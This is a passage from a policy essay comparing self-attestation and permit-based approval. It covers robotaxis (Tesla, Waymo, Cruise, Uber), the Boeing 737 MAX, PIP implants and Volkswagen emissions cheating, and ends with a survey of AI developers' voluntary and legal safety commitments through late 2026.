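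NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions on 10 September and required answers under oath. One question was whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls in order to certify the car, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). If it had, removing them could break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and replied. The public version of its reply is a single sentence stating that the whole file is confidential. NHTSA had announced no finding by early November. On 3 December, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month, according to *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics, 2026).

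Tesla could have asked NHTSA for an exemption instead of self-certifying the Cybercab. The agency can exempt a vehicle from some standards if the maker provides a detailed analysis showing that it is at least as safe overall as a car that meets them. An exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and Tesla had not applied for one when the audit began, according to WardsAuto. Zoox, another robotaxi company, petitioned NHTSA and got its approval in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*).

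The first 1,000 Cybercabs would have fitted within the exemption limit of 2,500. But Musk's plans depend on making millions, as Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains, so Tesla gains far more from a certification that stands than from an exemption. Losing the dispute may also do Tesla little harm, because NHTSA is rewriting eight sets of standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, to remove what it considers unnecessary barriers to automated vehicles. If NHTSA finishes soon, a future Cybercab could comply without any argument over the word "applicable". The agency insists that the existing standards remain in force until then.

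### A written statement in Texas and Arizona

Until 2025, Texas law barred state agencies from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. That year the legislature passed Senate Bill 2807, which lifted the ban and required companies to get authorization before carrying passengers or goods without a human driver. The state began enforcing the requirement on 28 May 2026.

To get the authorization, a company acknowledges a written statement about its vehicles. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists six points:

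1. The vehicle can obey Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws.
2. It has a recording device.
3. Its automated driving system complies with federal law.
4. If the system fails, the vehicle can reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping somewhere safe.
5. The owner has registered and titled it in Texas.
6. It has the required insurance.

The company must also certify that it has given the state police a plan explaining how emergency workers should deal with the vehicle. It pays no fee, and the authorization doesn't expire.

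Although Texas calls this an authorization, it works as an attestation. The department must approve an application once it has verified that the required statements are included, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). Officials cannot refuse a company because they doubt that its cars can obey traffic laws. The third point also covers the federal safety standards, so a company that certifies its own car to NHTSA can rely on that certification for its statement to Texas. If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab doesn't comply, Tesla's statement to Texas would probably be untrue as well.

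The new rule does give Texas a register in which companies list their active vehicles, and police officers and the public can look up whether an operator has an authorization. A year earlier, even the federal regulator, NHTSA, lacked this information. NHTSA sent Tesla a nine-page letter of questions before the company started its first robotaxi service in Austin, according to Insurance Journal (2025). On 1 July 2025, after the service had started, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote again to ask, among other things, how many vehicles Tesla was operating. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that Tesla replied in meetings and requested confidentiality.

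Texas can now suspend or restrict an authorization, but only slowly. The department must first find that a vehicle is unsafe and that its operation has caused serious injury or is likely to. It then sends the company its evidence and gives it a "reasonable period" to fix the problem. The company can end the process by certifying that it has fixed the problem and explaining how. If it doesn't, the department issues a decision, which the company has 10 days to challenge. The department then has up to 10 more days to review the decision before any suspension or restriction takes effect. If the company appeals further and the state doesn't hold a hearing within about 60 days, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

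The department can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents, so Texas law allows faster action over paperwork than over a dangerous car. The slower process for dangerous cars is partly a safeguard against officials shutting down a business arbitrarily, but it means that a company under suspicion attests again, this time that it has fixed the fault.

Arizona also requires a written certification. Its governor introduced the requirement by executive order on 1 March 2018 for vehicles operating with nobody aboard, and the legislature later made it law. The certification covers much the same subjects as the Texas statement, including traffic laws and what the vehicle does when its system fails.

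### Permits and test miles in California

In California a company must first get a state permit to test with a driver in the car, then one to test without a driver, and then a deployment permit to operate outside the testing programme. It needs separate permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out the rules adopted in 2026, including what an application for deployment must contain.

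A company that wants to deploy driverless cars must certify that it has driven at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads under a driverless testing permit, in the conditions where it plans to operate. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without. The application must include a year of crash reports, along with records of braking events and of vehicles that got stuck. It must also describe a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case must cover topics including the AI system, cybersecurity and daily operations. Officials can ask for more information and consult outside experts.

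A fleet of 20 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would reach the 50,000-mile minimum in 25 days, so it is not a serious obstacle for a large company. It is also a weak test of safety. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have about 6.7 crashes with a reported injury per million miles on the kinds of street it uses. At that rate, an average human driver would have a 71 percent chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash, and software that crashed this way twice as often would have a 51 percent chance. The mileage can reveal a very bad system, but officials have to rely on the safety case to tell a good system from a mediocre one.

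California's approval also relies partly on what the company reports. The company certifies its own test mileage, and the rule requires a description of the safety case and its evidence but no independent test of the car. The applicant collects the data, as in the FDA's drug reviews.

### Waymo's crashes by city

Waymo voluntarily publishes its crash rates, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It counts its crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA and compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities. It raises the human crash rate to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, and it adjusts for where in each city its cars drive.

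The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, made a separate comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using data from 2021 to 2024. IIHS counted crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt. The sample covered about 50 million driverless miles.

| City | State's rule | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's estimate of the difference | IIHS estimate, all police-reportable crashes |
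|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Written certification | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| Austin | Written statement, enforced since May 2026 | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% (small sample) |
| San Francisco area | Permits | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | Permits | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |

Both comparisons indicate that Waymo's cars are considerably safer than human drivers. The two analyses are most alike for injury crashes, where IIHS found 81 percent fewer and Waymo found 82 percent fewer. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure would still be about 74 percent. IIHS is independent of Waymo but had to use the company's mileage figures.

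The city figures can't show whether notification or permits work better, because the result depends on the measure. Waymo had 0.55 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and Austin combined, compared with 0.76 in the two Californian cities, where it needs permits. But human drivers also crash more often in the Californian cities. Waymo had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, compared with 75 percent fewer in Phoenix and Austin.

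The roads probably explain most of this. The human crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, and Waymo's reduction differs more between San Francisco and Los Angeles, which have the same rule, than between the two groups of cities. The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo found its largest reduction and IIHS found a modest one. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and IIHS didn't describe adjusting for the parts of the city where Waymo drives most.

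Most of Waymo's Austin miles also predate Texas's enforcement of its rule, so they can't be evidence of the written statement's effect. And Waymo would have little reason to write worse software for Phoenix than for Los Angeles, even though Arizona requires less proof. If California's review led Waymo to fix a fault, passengers in Arizona would presumably benefit too, and a comparison between the states would not show this benefit.

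### Tesla in Austin

Tesla's safety record is harder to judge because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven. IIHS found that only Waymo provided its driverless mileage, so no one can calculate other companies' crash rates from the federal data.

In July 2026 Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla chose what to count as notable, but even if the term covers every crash that hurts someone, this is weak evidence of safety. By Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, average drivers would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and a 29 percent chance of having none, compared with an 82 percent chance for a fleet as safe as Waymo's. Tesla's claim is consistent with either level of safety.

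The Cybercab was then in eight crashes in about two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four of the eight happened in driverless taxi service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two with reported injuries happened during higher-speed tests with a test driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Most crashes that companies report to NHTSA are minor. IIHS reviewed 736 of them and judged that only 22 percent were serious enough that a driver would probably report them to the police.

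Without the mileage, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether eight crashes is many or few. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, argues that the company's robotaxi crashes have risen faster than its robotaxi miles. The claim may be right, but it deserves less weight than either Waymo comparison because outsiders have to estimate the miles or rely on what Tesla releases.

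A state can remove one difference, the reporting gap, by changing its rules. California requires applicants to report their test mileage and crashes, so officials can calculate a crash rate before deciding on the application. Texas requires neither in its written statement.

California's rule would also have kept Tesla's Austin service off the state's roads at first. When that service began in 2025, Tesla's California permit allowed it to test automated cars only with a driver. Tesla claims 380,000 miles, more than seven times California's minimum for a deployment permit, but a company must drive that minimum under a state testing permit, and miles from elsewhere can count only for heavy trucks. The amount of driving is therefore less of an obstacle for Tesla than having to do it where California officials can require reports. Whether this delay protected Californians or only kept a useful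 service from them depends on the service's crash rate, which Tesla hasn't made public.

### What officials knew about Uber and Cruise

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the backup driver was looking at a phone.

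Arizona officials knew very little about the car. The certification the governor had introduced 17 days before the crash applied to vehicles with nobody aboard, so it didn't cover a test car with a backup driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, later listed the state's insufficient oversight as a contributing factor. Uber soon stopped its tests in every city, and the governor suspended its right to test in Arizona eight days after the crash.

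Uber had obtained a California testing permit in 2017 and held it when the crash killed Herzberg, so California's first-stage check had let in the same company with the same technology. This makes it doubtful that California's permit would have saved her life. The permit meant that Californian officials knew who was testing and received reports, but it didn't give them the expertise to judge whether the software could recognise a person with a bicycle.

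Texas may have a similar gap, since its authorization covers commercial driving without a human driver. The federal regulator, NHTSA, identified 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars with Avride's driving system, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had pulled into the path of other vehicles and hit stationary objects. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 May 2026, and Avride recalled 223 vehicles on 20 August, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. NHTSA could act because it already had the crash reports, which didn't depend on any state authorization.

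The Cruise case shows how little a permit helps if the permit holder withholds information. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met state officials the next day and showed them a video. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the officials saw the video only up to the car's first stop and learned of the dragging from another agency. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate said staff had meant to play the full video but had internet trouble and didn't mention the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash, for safety reasons and for misrepresentation.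 Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to NHTSA.

Cruise had passed California's prior checks, and officials knew far more about it than Arizona had known about Uber. They still depended on the company to learn the most important fact about the crash, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California's 2026 rules require a data recorder that stores the 30 seconds before a collision, but the dragging happened afterwards. A regulator that wanted a second source, like the employers' reports that kept Danish taxpayers honest, would have to get the recording directly from the car or from witnesses.

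The permit requirement did give California a permit to suspend when it wanted Cruise's driverless cars off the road. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, including those in Texas and Arizona, where it needed no comparable approval.

### California's freeway bar

California likewise banned Waymo's cars from state freeways in November 2026. On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, as *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) and other outlets reported. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. The construction-site incident involved no collision or injury, but the DMV found that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered work zones despite earlier corrective action, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid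 "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

On 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident, the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit, which it announced on 17 November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the order applied only in California, but that Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. This was the second such pause in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter).

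California had already allowed Waymo on its freeways, so the state had either missed this weakness in its review or accepted it. Waymo's crash statistics didn't reveal it either, because the company's human benchmarks leave out freeways. An 82 percent reduction in injury crashes on city streets is good evidence about safety on those streets, but it is a poor guide to how a car will behave at a freeway lane closure.

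| Case | What officials had beforehand | Action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Arizona, 2018 | No certification for cars with a backup driver | Governor suspended testing | 8 days after a death |
| Cruise, California, 2023 | Permit applications and crash reports | State suspended driverless permits | 22 days after a serious injury |
| Avride, Texas, 2026 | Federal crash reports | Recall and software update | 106 days from the federal investigation to the recall |
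| Waymo, California, 2026 | Permit applications and crash reports | State restricted freeway driving | 6 days after the Burlingame incident |

Permit states don't always act faster. Arizona stopped Uber sooner than California stopped Cruise, mainly because Uber's crash killed someone and couldn't be overlooked, while Cruise gave an incomplete account of its crash. But California could restrict Waymo before anyone was hurt. Under its new law, Texas might also have judged the work-zone incidents likely to cause serious injury, but it would then have had to give Waymo time to certify a fix. Texans benefited from California's quicker procedure because Waymo applied the restriction everywhere, but they couldn't count on that with a company that operated only in Texas.

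### Who enters, and when

Crashes per mile are a poor measure of what a state's rule achieves, because the worst outcomes are rare. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury in 271 million miles. If we split those among the states, a single crash could reverse the ranking, and deaths are rarer still. Waymo also has most of the publicly known driverless miles, so comparing states largely means comparing Waymo's record in different places.

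The rules more clearly affect where companies start. Uber left California for Arizona rather than apply for a permit. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before San Francisco and three before Los Angeles. Tesla started both its robotaxi service and the Cybercab in Austin, and Avride also went to Texas.

Other reasons probably contributed. Phoenix has fewer injury crashes per mile than the other three cities, so a cautious company might have started there whatever the rules were. Tesla has a large factory near Austin. California's permits didn't keep serious companies out, since more than half of Waymo's driverless miles are there.

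A permit seems most likely to delay or deter companies that can't yet document their safety, or would rather not. Some of these companies are careless, but others are small, with good technology and little money for paperwork, as with the inexperienced device makers that submitted many more products after the FDA relaxed its rules. To find out how many of each a permit keeps away, we would need crash rates for the companies that went to Texas or Arizona instead. Most of those companies don't publish the mileage needed to calculate these rates, and neither Texas's written statement nor the federal reporting rules require them to.

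## When the checker fails: aircraft, implants and diesel cars

Cruise had passed California's checks before its staff failed to tell officials that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. The Boeing 737 MAX, PIP breast implants and Volkswagen's diesel cars also had approval before they went on sale, and each turned out to be dangerous or unlawful. Investigators have since worked out how these products were approved, in most detail for the 737 MAX.

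### Boeing employees who checked for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. It delegates much of the checking to "authorized representatives", employees of the manufacturer who confirm on the FAA's behalf that parts of the design meet its rules. The FAA used to approve each representative. Later the manufacturer chose them, and the FAA approved only its selection method. FAA approval therefore included a good deal of self-attestation, because the representatives worked for the manufacturer even though they owed a duty to the FAA.

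Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, according to a timeline from the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020). The FAA, which is part of that department, approved the plane in March 2017, so the agency had more than five years to find out how the plane worked.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two. On 29 October 2018, false readings from that sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. Less than five months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same kind of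 failure. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what Boeing disclosed. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that Boeing told the FAA, whose guidance assumes a response within four seconds |
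| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | An authorized representative agreed to the plan; no evidence that they told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds | Hours later, FAA officials who didn't know of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
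| June 2016 | After a test flight, a representative raised concerns about MCAS and faulty sensor readings, which colleagues discounted | The representative didn't pass the concerns on |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that a warning about conflicting sensor readings didn't work on most of the planes | Boeing acknowledged the fault only after the first crash |

The representatives were close enough to the design to see some of the danger. At least four of them knew about the simulator result, but the committee's staff found no evidence that any of them reported it to the FAA. Boeing said it had no duty to share the documents that recorded the result, and the staff accepted that some of the representatives' failures to report did not break FAA rules. A company could therefore have followed every disclosure rule and still not shared its most useful test result with the regulator.

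The inspector general also found that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes to MCAS, including the large increase in its power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

Boeing had a strong financial interest in the FAA seeing MCAS as a minor addition. Its contract with Southwest Airlines required it to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 planes on firm order and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million with this customer alone. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

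Some people inside Boeing were also uninformed. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled to respond to it. Teal told the committee's staff that he had relied on the program's engineers. He apparently gave his approval in good faith on incomplete information, and the experiments on honesty couldn't test approvals of that kind.

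The faulty warning shows a different weakness. As with Canada's licensed supplements, customers were buying something other than what the regulator had approved. The design the FAA approved included the warning, but more than 80 percent of the planes lacked a working one. A representative agreed to put off the repair until 2020, and Boeing had delivered about 200 planes with the fault by the first crash.

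Other reviewers were less critical of the FAA than the committee's staff, who blamed "grossly insufficient oversight". A special committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation found the FAA's certification procedures effective overall, according to AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification*. In 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but also found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The special committee may be right about most aircraft, but the MAX was certified under the established process, so its failures count against that process.

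### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded to several of these failures in December 2020 with the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which has sections on disclosing safety-critical information and limiting delegation. The FAA must once again approve the manufacturer's representatives itself and must appoint safety advisers to stay in touch with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Manufacturers must also comprehensively analyse the safety of design changes.

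It is now illegal to pressure a representative or assign them other work that interferes with certification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* explains. Supervisors who do so can face civil penalties, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. Congress also deleted an instruction that the FAA "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual, as shown in the US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

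These changes resemble the Gujarat reform of pollution auditing, in which researchers changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and whether anyone rechecked their work. The FAA now has a say in who the representatives are, but an important part of the Gujarat reform is missing, because Boeing still pays the representatives and decides on their careers. A ban on pressure helps only if a representative is willing to complain about an employer, and nearly three in ten of those who answered Boeing's survey were worried about doing that.

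A second review can also go wrong in the same way as the first. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that when the FAA was recertifying the MAX after the crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing had kept its own measurement of that reaction time to itself since 2012. The inspector general's office still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One asks the FAA to update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology, such as MCAS, in old designs.

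### Announced visits to an implant factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under the European system in which private certifiers, called notified bodies, check high-risk devices. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's design file and quality system and visited the factory with advance notice. PIP's paperwork described an approved medical silicone, but for years the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved one, until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

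A factory that knows when the inspector is coming can hide the wrong material and have the right records ready. The certifier could have tested some implants or compared PIP's purchases with its sales. For example, a company that sells 100,000 implants containing 300 grams of silicone each needs 30 tonnes of silicone. If its supplier has invoices for only five tonnes, an accountant could find the fraud without entering the factory. Invoices would have provided a check like the employers' reports that deterred Danish taxpayers from hiding income.

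Injured women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, and had to act only when it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This left a gap, because a certifier that relies on announced visits and paperwork is unlikely to find such evidence. French courts reached conflicting decisions on whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU's 2017 device regulation narrowed the gap by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits and test samples.

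### A test that cars could recognise

To get emissions approval, Volkswagen's diesel cars had to pass a laboratory test in which a car on rollers follows a published schedule of speeds while instruments measure its exhaust. Volkswagen programmed its engines to recognise the test conditions and to use their pollution controls fully only then. Outside researchers fitted portable instruments to some of the cars, drove them on ordinary roads and measured far more nitrogen oxide than the law allowed. American regulators investigated, and in September 2015 they publicly accused the company of cheating.

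Repeating the test would not have helped, because repetition reduces errors due to luck but not an error built into every test. Requiring several passes works in the earlier example of approval under uncertainty because a bad product fails most tests. A product that can detect the test and change its behaviour passes every time.

Buying the cars from a dealer wouldn't have helped either if the regulator had then run the same test. That precaution guards against companies submitting specially modified samples, as some computer makers allegedly did when the FCC still approved their machines. Every affected Volkswagen carried the cheating software, so the regulator needed a test the software wasn't designed to detect.

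### Causes the three failures share

| Cause | 737 MAX | PIP | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant supplied the evidence | Boeing controlled which results and design changes reached the FAA | PIP kept the records that the certifier reviewed | Volkswagen wrote the software and knew what it did |
| The checker depended on the applicant | The FAA relied on Boeing's staff for labour and expertise | PIP paid its certifier | Not the main problem, since an independent laboratory would have got the same result |
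| The company could predict the check | Less important | It knew when visitors were coming | It knew the test schedule |
| Nobody took a proper second look | Boeing didn't redo its failure analysis after the MCAS redesign | The certifier didn't test finished implants | Regulators didn't routinely measure the cars on the road |

The features in this table did not necessarily cause the failures, because inquiries examine only the cases that went wrong. If 90 percent of all approvals, good and bad, rested on the applicant's own evidence, and this had no effect on safety, there would still be a 73 percent chance that three failures picked at random all had this feature. The FDA approves drugs on the basis of company trials, and many of those drugs work well. We can be more confident about a cause when investigators can trace it to the harm, as with the warnings about MCAS that went no further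 than the representatives.

Hindsight adds to the problem. The House committee's staff had roughly 600,000 pages of documents, many of them internal to Boeing or the FAA. A similar search through the records of a safe airliner would probably also find some engineers' worries and dismissive replies, but nobody has a reason to look.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases without knowing how many products each system approved and how many of those were bad, including the ones nobody caught. The cases don't favour self-attestation either. If Boeing, PIP and Volkswagen had only needed to sign a statement, they would have had the same reasons to hide the truth, and fewer people would have been entitled to ask questions.

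### Features of the checks that worked better

McAllister's study of eight American third-party programs partly corrects for this selection, because it includes successes as well as failures. The study draws on official documents and 20 interviews, and it doesn't measure injuries. In the study, "worked" mostly means that a program's checks seemed reliable and the agency had the resources to run it, so the lessons are more about administration than harm.

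The FCC's program for radio equipment worked well partly because a laboratory can measure whether a device complies. Approval had taken 30 to 90 days, and private certifiers often cut that to a few days. The FCC withheld from private certifiers the devices they couldn't yet judge, mostly new technology, until it had published a way to measure them. A similar rule at the FAA might have kept MCAS with the agency's own engineers, but only if Boeing had called it new. Boeing's 2013 plan shows how an applicant can avoid such a rule through the way it describes a system.

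Regulators also need to see the checkers at work. In a trial of private certification for imported farmed shrimp, the FDA asked six certifiers to assess themselves, and with few exceptions they reported meeting most of its criteria. Officials then visited the certifiers' offices and found that most did not fully meet the majority of the criteria. The officials also assessed 28 audits of shrimp processors and farms against 11 critical skills. Auditors showed only three of those skills in a majority of the audits, and they showed an understanding of how to identify and control the product's hazards in only four audits. Some certifiers had applied another country's standards.

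Even when auditors visit a company, they can miss serious problems if they mainly read its records. Private auditors gave the Peanut Corporation of America a "superior" rating before its products caused a salmonella outbreak, although the company's own tests had found contamination. McAllister notes that long checklists can make this worse, because an auditor can complete the list and still miss a risk that isn't on it. The predictable emissions test that Volkswagen cheated on had a more serious form of this weakness, but a checklist can miss risks even when the company is honest.

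Surprise visits would help with both problems, but a certifier has little reason to make them voluntarily, since they may annoy a paying client. Investigators found that organic milk certifiers weren't making unannounced inspections, which the rules didn't require. McAllister suggests that regulators make consent to surprise visits a condition of certification.

After its embarrassment over the petrol-powered alarm clock, Energy Star added checks on products that had already been certified. Every year, each certifier must test at least 10 percent of the models it has certified, half chosen at random and half referred by the government. A certifier with 2,000 models would test at least 100 random ones. If all 100 passed, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent, but the government would know far more than it does about declared electronics, for which no such sample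 exists.

The results of a check also have to reach the regulator. Under a food safety law, accredited laboratories must send certain results directly to the FDA, and an auditor who finds a serious risk to public health must notify the agency immediately. A dairy industry group objected that this would discourage companies from hiring auditors. That worry is reasonable where audits are voluntary, but a company can't avoid the duty by not hiring an auditor if the law requires an outside check. A similar duty on Boeing's representatives would have covered the simulator result.

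Regulators can't oversee checkers without enough staff. In 2007 the federal organic food program had nine employees and a budget of $1.5 million to oversee certifiers around the world. Auditors later found that the program had never visited five of its 44 foreign certifiers and had taken more than two years to visit another 24. Removing a bad checker can also be slow. In 2007 the workplace safety regulator told one testing laboratory that it no longer appeared independent, because its new majority owner also held a large stake in a manufacturer of electrical products. Six years later the regulator still hadn't made a final decision.

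McAllister advises agencies to keep full control where preventing a particular failure is paramount, and warns that supervising private checkers can cost more than doing the checks directly. In the shrimp trial, at least four officials spent three to five days at the headquarters of each of six certifiers. With four officials per visit, that comes to between 72 and 120 working days before the FDA had examined any shrimp.

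## What AI developers' commitments have achieved so far

Unlike Boeing, a frontier AI developer outside China generally doesn't need approval to release a product. Since 2023, these companies have instead made written safety commitments. The early ones were voluntary and there was no penalty for breaking them, but California and the European Union have since written similar duties into law.

### From promises to legal duties

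In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behaviour), to protect unreleased model weights, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. The White House didn't set up any way to monitor the companies or any penalty for breaking a promise.

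At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept this promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that twelve companies had published a framework, but six others that had promised one, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not.

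California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now legally requires large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about how they follow the framework. The law exempts statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so it would probably not protect an executive who signed without checking. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law still relies on self-attestation, backed by penalties, because no official reviews the framework or the model before release.

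New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. Bills in Congress would add a federal regulator, but none has become law.

The EU's AI Act gives officials more power to check a company's statements. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, including by simulated attack, but the Act doesn't require a third party to take part. The European AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company, including for misleading answers. The developers' duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine a year later.

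A code of practice explains how to meet these duties, and companies that sign it must give their frameworks to the AI Office. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the code to help show that they comply, but this doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Schwab and colleagues report that the EU has since deleted the European Commission's power to extend a code to everyone, so its detailed requirements bind only the companies that agreed to them.

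The newest American commitment, an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It promises internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

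The accord had no dates until 3 December. Each company has now agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House says each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). None of the deadlines is for a finished audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and a company that misses one faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

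| Commitment | What the company signs or publishes | Who checks | Cost of a false statement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Eight promises | Nobody assigned | None set | Voluntary |
| Seoul, 2024 | A promise to publish a safety framework | Nobody assigned | None set | Voluntary; several signatories late |
| California's SB 53 | A framework and safety reports | The attorney general, after the fact | Civil penalty | In force |
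| New York's RAISE Act | A framework and safety reports | The state, after the fact | Civil penalty | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Test results and risk documents; a framework, for those who sign the code | The AI Office, usually after release | Fine | In force; the code is optional |
| White House accord, 2026 | A promise of controls, audits and board review | Auditors whom the companies hire | None set | Auditors due by 31 December |

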